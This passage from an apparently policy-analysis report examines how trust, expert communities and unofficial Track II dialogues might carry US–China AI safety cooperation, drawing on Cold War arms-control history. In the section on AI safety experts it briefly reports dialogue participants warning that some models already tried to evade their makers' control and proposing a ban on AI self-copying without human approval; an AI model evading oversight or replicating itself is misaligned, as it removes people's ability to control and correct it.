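Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, trace how this happened on the Soviet side. Gorbachev's advisers had persuaded him that neither country could be safe unless both were. He first met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and came away thinking that they could work together. In 1986, during talks in Stockholm on conventional forces, he accepted inspections that the Soviet General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed. His military adviser accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

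At their second summit, in Reykjavik that October, the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Gorbachev was disappointed, but he began to distinguish between Reagan, whose motives he thought were peaceful, and the hawks in Washington. In 1987 he stopped demanding limits on the shield as a condition for a deal on the missiles, agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and offered to give up the missiles in Asia as well as in Europe.

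Kydd's book treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal of the period. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1988 Gorbachev also announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. A state that wanted to expand was unlikely to make such cuts, so Americans had good reason to raise their estimate of *p*. The probability model describes this change in American beliefs well.

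It is less clear why Gorbachev took the risk. The Americans had given him little in return, so he had few costly signals to learn from. Wheeler and colleagues think his meetings with Reagan made up for the lack of signals. The Reagan administration also refrained from exploiting his concessions. According to Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, it did not try to undermine the Soviet system, did not gloat in public, and kept negotiating on arms despite disputes over human rights and spying.

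One rival explanation is that the Soviet economy was so weak that any leader would have made the same concessions. Wheeler and colleagues agree that the economy mattered, but argue that Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have chosen confrontation. This seems right, but it is clearer evidence that Gorbachev's ideas mattered than that his trust in Reagan did.

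The other explanation fits Kydd's model. The Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so American cheating on INF would not have left it defenceless. This is the earlier case where exploitation hurts little and a *p* of 1/3 is enough. Wheeler and colleagues answer that Soviet generals did feel vulnerable and that Gorbachev put his own position at risk. Reagan had lost the Senate and was caught in the Iran-Contra scandal, so he might have failed to deliver even if he was sincere.

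The records also suggest some caution about how much trust there was, since people who have ended a conflict together may remember more trust than they felt. In his 1996 memoirs, Gorbachev called an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex.

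Whatever trust Reagan and Gorbachev had did not extend to every issue. At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev said that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share milking machines. He judged an offer on one issue by American behaviour on another, so his distrust carried over. Chinese officials could object in the same way to an American offer to share AI safety methods while Washington restricts chip sales.

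Carry-over could also be positive. The release of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986 was not directly related to missiles, but Shultz later wrote that it impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. They seem to have thought that a government which treated its own people better would also be safer to deal with, which in Kydd's terms means they put *q* fairly high.

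That reasoning would have failed for biological weapons. While the Soviet Union was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors, it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Historians still argue about how much Gorbachev knew and when, but the compliance his state showed with the missile treaty did not extend to the convention.

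### Missed opportunities

If trust matters, we should also find states that wanted compatible things but failed to agree because they didn't trust each other. Larson (2000) argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* that this happened repeatedly during the Cold War. She examines five possible turning points in Soviet–American relations, beginning with the two years after Stalin died in 1953, and finds that the two sides' goals were often complementary.

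The Austrian treaty of 1955 shows how hard it can be for a cooperative act to build trust between rivals. President Dwight Eisenhower had named such a treaty as one way for Stalin's successors to prove their sincerity. They signed it and withdrew their troops, but no wider settlement followed. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tended to attribute friendly Soviet acts to weakness and hostile ones to the Soviet character. The political scientist Ole Holsti later called this habit the inherent bad faith model.

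On the relational account, Dulles could not read the signal in the Soviet withdrawal from Austria because nothing had changed his image of the enemy. A rationalist would say that he thought a hostile state might also have withdrawn. He had some grounds for this, because a neutral Austria separated NATO's forces in Germany from those in Italy, which also served Soviet military interests. The following year, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary.

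Larson's argument is hard to prove because we cannot know how 1955 would have gone with more trust. The two sides had complementary goals on some matters, but these did not settle the future of Germany, which divided them more than Austria did. Her cases still make it plausible that distrust does harm, and they show that a gesture achieves little when the receiver has already explained it away.

### Issue, state or person

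The accounts differ most over what trust attaches to, and this determines how far it can spread and how long it can last.

| Account | What trust attaches to | Carry-over to other issues | After a change of leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardin | Incentives on one issue | Where incentives are similar | Lasts if the incentives do |
| Kydd | The motives of a state | As far as motives match | Lasts if the successor shares them |
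| Wheeler | A particular leader | To whatever the two leaders control | Usually ends, unless others share it |
| Rathbun | The outlook of whoever is trusting | To most issues and partners | Depends on the successor's outlook |

Bonds between leaders could therefore produce the widest carry-over, but it might not last. George H. W. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president, yet he began his presidency in 1989 with a long review of US policy toward the Soviet Union. Wheeler told Jervis and colleagues that Bush liked Gorbachev after their Malta summit that December but kept weighing the risks, particularly that Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics. The INF Treaty remained in force long after Reagan and Gorbachev, who had signed it, left office. Inspections continued until 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying that a Russian missile violated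 it.

Leaders who trust each other can use that trust to set up cooperation that continues after they are gone. The University of Birmingham's *Can Adversaries Become Friends?* describes how Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle prayed together in Reims cathedral in 1962. The next year they signed a treaty that required their successors to meet regularly, and Franco-German cooperation outlasted them both. But France and West Germany were already allies and members of the European Coal and Steel Community.

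The Geneva channel for AI dialogue lapsed when Biden left office. The 2026 arrangements depend heavily on Trump and Xi, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If they do trust each other, they have about two years to turn that into procedures that officials on both sides would keep using under another president.

### Visibility instead of trust

Many people who wrote about the AI talks in 2026 doubted that trust was necessary. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, called trust unrealistic and argued for mutual visibility, in which each government knows what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. Without that visibility, each will assume the other is neglecting safety to win. According to Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks the two countries can reduce AI risks without broad trust.

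In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks the two countries should exchange information about AI failures to make miscalculation less likely, but should not expect strategic trust. She adds that Western officials tend to see trust as something that rules and transparency can build, while Chinese officials see it as a precondition for cooperation.

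Culture may explain less of the difference than she suggests. In the early 1980s Soviet diplomats also said that arms agreements had to rest on some mutual trust, while the Americans demanded inspections because they had no such trust. The Soviet Union was more secretive than the United States, as China is now, and both had reason to see inspection as a one-sided demand. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that AI safety talks could become another way to contain the country.

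Visibility can only partly replace trust, because letting a rival see anything carries a risk. A report of an AI accident may reveal how capable a model is or how badly a company guards it. Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev had to trust Reagan to some extent before he could accept inspectors under the INF Treaty. But how much trust is needed depends on what the other side could do with the information. A rival could do little harm with a report that leaves out technical details, so even fairly suspicious governments could exchange such reports.

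*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Powers, 2025) defines trust as checking a partner less often after seeing enough cooperation. By this definition, the commentators are proposing cooperation without trust. That is possible, but it would probably produce little of the carry-over that trust could. If Washington believes Chinese AI reports because it can check them, it has learned that the checks work, and it would need separate checks for warheads or outbreaks.

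A channel can also create trust that lasts only as long as an emergency. Simon and Simon argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline* that the hotline lets leaders trust each other temporarily if they use it privately and both regard the situation as a crisis. Such trust is most useful when the leaders don't already trust each other personally. An AI incident channel might work the same way, and could prevent a war without making either government more trusting afterward.

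## Epistemic communities: experts as carriers of cooperation

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and may influence how governments respond to it. If American and Chinese experts agree on what makes AI dangerous, they might lead their governments to similar policies even while the two presidents distrust each other. Trust between presidents tends to end when one leaves office, but a scientist may work on one problem for forty years and advise several governments in that time. If these experts later turned to nuclear weapons or disease, they might lead their governments to similar policies there too.

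### What the experts have to share

Peter Haas, the son of Ernst Haas, gave the idea its standard definition in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. In the opening article, Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, requires that members have recognized expertise in a particular domain and share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act, such as a belief that governments should protect the sea;
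2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging evidence, which let them settle disagreements among themselves;
4. a common policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think people will be better off.

Other groups that try to influence policy usually lack at least one of these.

| Group | Agrees on causes | Shares values | Example |
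| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Whale biologists advising on catch limits |
| Profession | Yes | Not necessarily | Economists |
| Lobby or campaign | Not necessarily | Yes | Whaling companies, or campaigners against whaling |
| Government agency | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | A ministry protecting its budget |

A small part of a profession can still qualify as an epistemic community. Economists in general don't, but Haas thinks the followers of John Maynard Keynes might. He also suggests a way to tell experts from lobbyists. If new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would carry on.

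*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) adds that experts lose their authority if their policy aims seem to come from anything other than their knowledge. This could weaken the authority of AI experts, since many of those who know most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

### From uncertainty to similar policies

The causal argument starts with a problem that officials don't understand and whose outcome depends partly on what other countries do. In the 1980s, for example, no minister could tell from experience whether spray cans were thinning the ozone layer. Officials therefore look for advice, often after a shock. If experts in several countries offer the same diagnosis, each government can use it to work out its own interests. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep shaping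 policy after the shock passes. The governments adopt similar policies because they have accepted similar advice.

Cooperation that spreads through experts needs less trust than cooperation that spreads through leaders. An American official who believes an American scientist about a shared danger doesn't have to believe anything the Chinese government says. But a government that understands the danger is still tempted to leave the work of preventing it to the other side, so the official may want inspections or a way to punish cheating.

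### The Mediterranean, missile defence and Pugwash

Haas developed the theory by studying the Mediterranean, where coastal states adopted a joint plan against pollution in 1975. Many developing countries suspected that pollution rules would slow their industrial growth. The UN Environment Programme gave marine scientists in the region money and equipment to measure pollution, and ecologists gained influence in several governments. *Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) concludes that the plan empowered these experts, who then steered their governments towards new aims. In 1980 the governments agreed to control pollution from the land, which was harder than limiting dumping by ships.

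Egypt and Israel both signed the plan's founding convention in February 1976, little more than two years after fighting a war. The case shows that experts can help enemies cooperate on a shared problem. It is poor evidence that such cooperation carries over to other issues, because Sadat's visit to Jerusalem and American mediation explain the two countries' 1979 peace far better than marine science does.

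Experts who help start an agreement may not keep their influence over it. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett treat how the Mediterranean plan is run as a separate question from how it was created. Cross describes specialists who persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks, then lost influence once governments had accepted the idea.

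The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better example of cooperation between rivals. Around 1960, American scientists and strategists worked out why missile defences could be dangerous. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles, and in a crisis the defended country might be tempted to strike first. Several of them took posts in the Kennedy administration. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that these scientists and strategists played a key role in creating an understanding of arms control that other countries came to share.

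When American leaders proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Soviet scientists were not convinced at first either, and that American scientists worked hard to persuade them at international meetings. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defended sites.

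Cross notes that the community in Adler's case was American, not transnational. Experts in the two countries did not have to agree at the start, so Chinese researchers could likewise join an AI safety community that began elsewhere, or persuade its members to change their views. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to sign, which was to stop an American system that might prove better than its own. The influence of Adler's experts is probably a better explanation of why both governments could see a limit on defence as sensible than of why they signed when they did.

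Many of the Soviet–American arguments took place at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace how such contacts affected Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial role, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened the case for moderate policies. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) gives them part of the credit for the halt in nuclear tests that Gorbachev announced in July 1985.

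The following year, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Governments had argued about such monitoring for decades. The scientists showed it was possible, although a treaty banning all tests took another ten years and has never entered into force.

### Who chooses the experts?

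Leaders can pick advisers who agree with them. Ronald Reagan liked the idea of a missile shield and listened to the physicist Edward Teller, who encouraged it, although most of the arms control community opposed it. Haas accepts that leaders often want advice to justify a decision, to put one off, or to have someone to blame later. He adds that experts brought in for these reasons sometimes take policy in a direction the leader did not intend.

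Pugwash participants were supposed to attend as individuals, but governments interfered there too. According to Evangelista and colleagues, China kept political control of its delegation. The White House was sometimes in close contact with American participants, and in the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

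The Soviet reformers of the 1980s are a particular problem for the theory. In *Ideas do not float freely*, Risse-Kappen (1994) hesitates to call them an epistemic community, because their agreement rested more on shared values than on shared knowledge and their expertise was "recognized" only once Gorbachev came to power and relied on it. Similar ideas about security circulated in West Germany and the United States, with different results. Risse-Kappen attributes much of the difference to each country's political institutions, which determine whether outsiders can reach decision-makers and build a coalition.

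Access and influence can move in opposite directions. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that supporters of disarmament became freer to promote their policies in Moscow after 1989 but less successful at getting them carried out. In a centralized state, few people can reach the leader, but one who does may change policy quickly. China today is probably closer to the Soviet Union of 1985 in this respect. American experts can approach dozens of offices, but they face rival experts in most of them.

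A more basic objection is that experts may agree because a government has already chosen a policy and rewards those who support it. This objection is fairly weak in the ABM case, because American experts argued against missile defences roughly a decade before the treaty. In the Soviet case, the ideas also came before the policy, but the government did not adopt them until it had a leader who wanted them. Experts seem to influence which options a government considers more than when it acts.

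Experts can also agree on something false. Haas cites work on the years before 1914, when military thinkers across Europe overrated the advantages of attacking. Meetings that spread sound ideas about AI among experts could spread mistaken ones too.

### Do the same people carry cooperation to another danger?

Haas's theory gives some reason to doubt that experts can carry cooperation from one issue to another. It defines an epistemic community partly by its expertise in a particular domain, so a physicist whom ministers trust on warheads has no special authority on viruses. But Haas also thinks that experts can show officials how one issue affects another, and someone who knows two subjects is well placed to do that.

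The American biologist Matthew Meselson, for example, joined the US arms control agency for the summer of 1963 to work on nuclear weapons, and soon switched to biological ones. He later pressed Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, to end the American biological weapons programme, which Nixon did in 1969. Pugwash had taken up biological and chemical weapons at a conference in 1959. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty. Meselson and the Pugwash scientists helped make the case for a ban, but Nixon's generals also saw little use for the weapons. Contacts between scientists had not given the two countries' experts a common aim. In Moscow, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior member of the Academy of Sciences, was meanwhile urging the leadership to expand the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

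The most persuasive case is nuclear winter, where experts moved from climate to nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause famine far from the fighting. The Soviet modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov, who had worked with American climate scientists at their research centre in Colorado, reached similar results with a related model. Gorbachev later said these findings had encouraged him to act. Leaders may exaggerate such influences afterwards, but the contacts scientists had made through climate research clearly produced shared knowledge about nuclear war, because the new question required skills they already had.

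Career moves alone are much weaker evidence of spillover. The physicist John Holdren gave the Nobel lecture for Pugwash in 1995 and was Barack Obama's science adviser when the United States and China announced joint climate targets in 2014. But he had worked on energy for decades, and climate diplomats negotiated the targets.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell of Berkeley helped to develop software that detects nuclear explosions for the organisation preparing to enforce the test ban. He now helps to convene meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. These meetings have had no visible effect on nuclear testing. No one seems to have systematically studied how often experts change fields and what happens to official cooperation when they do, so well-known examples may give a misleading picture.

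### Do AI safety experts meet the definition?

Russell helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a statement from their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants compared their task with scientific cooperation during the Cold War and proposed limits on AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some models already tried to evade their makers' control, and asked governments to require developers to provide evidence of safety.

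Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote after the Bletchley summit and updated in early 2026. The UN's 40-member scientific panel has a similar job. Both summarize evidence without recommending particular policies. That may help them keep the support of governments with different views, but it means that neither body by itself has the policy aim Haas requires, though the participants in the dialogues do.

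The dialogues come close to having the shared values that the definition of an epistemic community requires. Members want to prevent catastrophes and keep advanced AI under human control, and Chinese and Western members have signed the same statements.

Beliefs about causes also overlap, including among Chinese experts closer to government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 survey of opinion, describes an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank. The essay cites the International AI Safety Report and warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the Safety Report's risk categories to propose an agenda for the official talks. But AI researchers in every country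 still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, so this criterion is only partly met.

Common standards of evidence are further off. Atmospheric chemists could measure chlorine in the ozone layer, while AI researchers have to judge future systems largely by testing present ones. In May 2025, Chinese, American and other researchers published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. They agreed on many of the questions, but researchers have no settled view of what evidence would show that a powerful model is safe. Xiao nevertheless lists testing methods and risk classification as areas where China and the United States could converge.

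Many Chinese and Western experts want ways to report incidents and prevent terrorist misuse, but their agreement on policy is shallow. In the May survey, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing but says that China would not accept safety rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also worries that governments will use safety to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange. An American expert could share her concerns about cyberattacks and loss of control and still support those restrictions.

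A small epistemic community therefore seems to exist around the dialogues, but its standards of evidence are weak, and it belongs to a much larger profession that doesn't share its aims. Governments have given it little role. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel over American objections, and trade negotiators now lead the AI dialogue for Washington. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge while officials make the decisions. She adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and need to be able to do so without worrying about future travel.

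Xiao suggests dealing with malfunctions of advanced models through a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience. If governments set one up, its membership would affect how far any cooperation could spread. A group of only model testers would probably keep to AI, while one that included biologists or engineers who understand nuclear warning systems could work on questions that connect AI with other risks, much as the atmospheric scientists who studied nuclear winter connected climate with nuclear war.

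## Track II dialogues: what passes into official policy

American and Chinese AI experts usually meet at events organised by universities, think tanks or foundations, where nobody can commit a government to anything. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about them in September 2026. These meetings mostly benefit the people who attend unless ideas from them reach officials, in which case the meetings are an inexpensive way to prepare agreements that governments aren't yet ready to discuss.

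### What can pass between the tracks

Diplomats call official talks Track I and talks among unofficial experts Track II. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the experts but speak only for themselves. The boundaries are loose. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, count as Track II both a peace plan drafted by former politicians and a summer camp for children from the two sides of a conflict.

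Transfer is the movement of ideas, texts or people from unofficial dialogue into official policy. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) calls this upward transfer. It also describes downward transfer, to the public, and lateral transfer, from one unofficial dialogue to another.

Track II dialogues pass into official policy most clearly when governments adopt a text the dialogues produced. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that Track II concepts influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. This influence falls slightly short of adopting a text, since the negotiators may have written their own wording.

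Governments can also take up an idea and work out the details themselves. India and Pakistan now notify each other before they test ballistic missiles, a measure that Kaye traces to unofficial forums. One Track II group promoted a pipeline to carry Iranian gas to both countries. Officials took up the idea, but India later dropped out of the negotiations.

Track II participants sometimes enter government and can bring ideas with them, but those ideas may not outlast their time in office. Mahmud Ali Durrani, a Pakistani general who had joined several Track II dialogues and written a book advocating cooperation with India, became ambassador to Washington in 2006 and later national security adviser. In January 2009 the prime minister dismissed him for confirming that the surviving gunman from the Mumbai attacks was Pakistani.

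Finally, leaders may use an unofficial contact in a crisis. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the television reporter John Scali met Alexander Feklisov, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, and the White House took Feklisov's suggestions for a deal as a message from Moscow. Soviet records later showed that Khrushchev had sent his own offer before Feklisov's report reached him. The contact therefore affected how the Americans read the offer but did not produce it. There is no public record of anyone using a contact from the US–China AI dialogues this way.

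### Routes to officials and to the public

Çuhadar and Dayton identified 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed organisers about how they hoped to influence the conflict. Of the 51 projects for professionals and other elites, 38 aimed at a concrete result, such as a plan for managing water, compared with only one of the 28 projects for ordinary citizens.

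Organisers who wanted to reach decision-makers tried above all to invite the right people to their dialogues. They also sent decision-makers papers, lobbied them, or brought in foreigners who had influence with them. One Israeli group that had held a dialogue on Jerusalem took its ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried some of these ideas in the negotiations, although the summit failed.

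Others tried to change public opinion through the media, opinion polls and peace campaigns to put pressure on leaders. The group behind the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial draft peace agreement, turned to the public after official talks collapsed. This route is much less promising for AI talks with China, where the public has few ways to press the leadership.

Most organisers had only a vague idea of how their well-connected participants would change policy. They held firm beliefs about what worked, but the beliefs conflicted and nobody had tested them. One organiser relied on senior figures, another on technical experts with political connections, and a third on journalists.

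### How much gets through

Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives affected the negotiation process, including what negotiators learned, more than the outcome. She found only one successful transfer to an outcome. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will for a deal.

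Because there was only one success, the study can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Political will alone could explain much of it. The study is more useful as a warning against relying on influential participants, because all four initiatives mainly did so and three had no such success. Çuhadar also found that transfer worked badly when it was lopsided. If only one side's experts go on to advise its negotiators, only that side's delegation arrives already familiar with the ideas.

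Kaye's comparison of the Middle East and South Asia covers many more meetings. She describes three stages: participants learn to think about security more cooperatively, they spread these ideas beyond the meetings, and governments change their policies. In the Middle East, about 100 events in the 1990s brought together some 750 people, around 200 of them from the military. Participants acquired a common vocabulary, but their ideas seldom spread to the wider public and led no government to make a large change in security policy. Some participants left with a worse opinion of the other side.

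South Asian dialogues got further than Middle Eastern ones. Kaye suggests that this was partly because the Indian and Pakistani publics were more open to reconciliation, and because the region's governments had diplomatic relations, which most Arab states did not have with Israel. The United States and China also have diplomatic relations. But Kaye also found that unofficial ideas are most likely to reach official policy when official relations are improving, so Track II may have the least effect when relations are getting worse, which is when governments most need it.

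### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with China

The closest precedent for the AI dialogues is a series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons, held from 2004 to 2019, usually twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for nearly all of the series. The main Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the military and the other with the foreign ministry. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes the talks' two main aims as finding out what China wanted and preparing the ground for official talks.

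Regular participants took three to five years to trust one another enough to speak frankly, and about as long to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, and "strategic stability" sounded like a plan to stop China's rise. In the late 2000s, Chinese participants began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's missile forces stayed away at first, then sat along the back wall, and eventually joined the table and presented papers.

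The Americans learned things they could not have read anywhere, including which policies Beijing was debating. Such information can be valuable without leading to cooperation, since a government may use it to compete more effectively with a rival.

The dialogue failed in its second aim, which was to bring about official talks. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's friendly 2013 summit, many Chinese participants said they would recommend such talks to Beijing. Pacific Forum CSIS's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (2015), which reported on a round attended by about 80 people, was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". Beijing still refused. The American side suspended the series in 2019, citing this refusal, the lack of any Beijing round in 2018 or 2019, and the falling rank of the Chinese delegates. Santoro's *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) reported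 that there were still no dedicated official talks on the subject.

The participants had apparently persuaded one another, but the Chinese participants could not persuade their government. China had far fewer warheads and probably saw secrecy as protection, and familiarity among experts would not have changed that. The two governments held a round of arms control talks in November 2023, but there is no public evidence that the earlier dialogue led to it.

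### Why influence is hard to prove

Santoro and Gromoll conclude that the dialogue was good for both countries, but both took part in it and Santoro helped to organise it. Michael Wheeler, in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), is more guarded and finds such talks worth continuing if nobody expects too much of them. A 2020 collection by Roberts, Yao and colleagues includes Chinese as well as American assessments, but the assessors had also taken part in the dialogue. Participants know most about what happened, but they also have reasons to view the dialogue favourably.

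De Vries and Maoz write in *Tracking for peace* that researchers have rarely examined whether Track II dialogues affect political reality. Their own study relies on the accounts of Israeli-Jewish participants.

Well-known successes are also misleading, because organisers publicise them and tend to keep quiet about failures. The most famous is Oslo, where Israeli academics and members of the Palestine Liberation Organization began meeting under Norwegian sponsorship, and their talks led to the 1993 peace accord. But Israel sent a senior diplomat to take over several months before the signing, so the final bargaining was official.

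Officials may also have been moving in the same direction already. *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* (Lieberfeld, 2002) found that meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress contributed directly to official decisions about negotiating. This is one of the better cases for Track II. The route to the government is known for one set of meetings, in England, because the Afrikaner philosopher Willie Esterhuyse was reporting to South Africa's intelligence service. However, the government had also begun secret talks with Nelson Mandela in prison, which suggests it was already interested in a settlement.

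If experts propose twenty ideas and governments adopt five, but would have adopted four of those anyway, the dialogue changed only one decision. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, and several doubted that anyone could trace an idea through its many versions. One organisation counted how often the UN envoy mentioned its work to the Security Council, but an envoy can praise a group and still ignore its advice. A better test would be to compare dated proposals with official texts and find out what each government thought before the proposals appeared.

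### Unofficial AI talks before the Lima statement

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Its leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, described it in the magazine *Noema* in 2020. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The newspaper's sources said the American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. The scientists' dialogues on AI safety also began in October 2023.

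These talks took place, and some participants had access to officials, but this is not evidence that the talks produced the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have credited them with it.

Track II had little to add to US policy, which already required human control. In May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. It is less clear why China agreed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official Geneva talks of May 2024, but its only evidence is that the talks came first. Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials to see the commitment as harmless, particularly through a centre as well connected as Tsinghua's. Or Xi may have wanted something to announce at his last meeting with Biden. Without Chinese records, there is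 no good way to choose between these explanations.

### What former officials think governments can do

Kimmel's poll, published before the September 2026 summit, gives some idea of how officials might receive proposals from the AI dialogues. Seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China and six people working on AI safety or in Track II rated twelve possible topics for the official AI talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on its value in reducing serious risks and on its feasibility (the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress).

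Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI safety and Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

The poll is very small, and its results are best read as the opinions of thirteen informed people. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the second group through contacts and referrals. If one of the seven had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, perhaps enough to change which topics came out above even. Kimmel also asked no Chinese officials, whose views matter at least as much.

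Still, the gap between the groups is plausible. Former officials have watched agreements with Beijing fail, while Track II participants mostly meet Chinese experts who already want to cooperate. The nuclear dialogue showed that such experts' enthusiasm is a poor guide to what their government will accept. The officials' confidence about nuclear risk may also stem partly from the understanding the two presidents had already reached on it.

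When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; misuse by non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Bessent had already named non-state actors as a focus of the talks in May, so government work on that topic should not be credited to the experts. Expert dialogues are more likely to contribute details that officials have not worked out, such as what counts as a reportable incident. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the AI talks, as it did for its new trade board with China. This would let experts without personal contacts submit proposals, although officials would not be required to read them closely.

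Ideas from AI dialogues are harder to transfer to other risks, because they have to reach different officials or experts. Only a few of the organisers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed had tried to pass results to other dialogues, and some said competition for funding discouraged it. An AI dialogue and a biosecurity dialogue could easily work on the same problem without sharing their results.

The most likely exceptions are proposals that already belong to two fields. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, wants to extend the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed rules for assessing risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If nuclear negotiators adopted his plan, researchers could compare the texts to confirm that an idea from the AI debate had entered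 nuclear policy. A general habit of cooperation among AI experts would be much harder to trace, and no one has shown that officials who handle nuclear weapons or disease outbreaks pick it up.

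## Compartmentalization: keeping risk cooperation apart from rivalry

Many diplomats would be content with AI cooperation that never spread to other issues, as long as it survived disputes over Taiwan or trade. They want compartmentalization, which means keeping cooperation on one issue separate from disputes and bargains on others. It is roughly the opposite of issue linkage, in which governments make one agreement depend on another.

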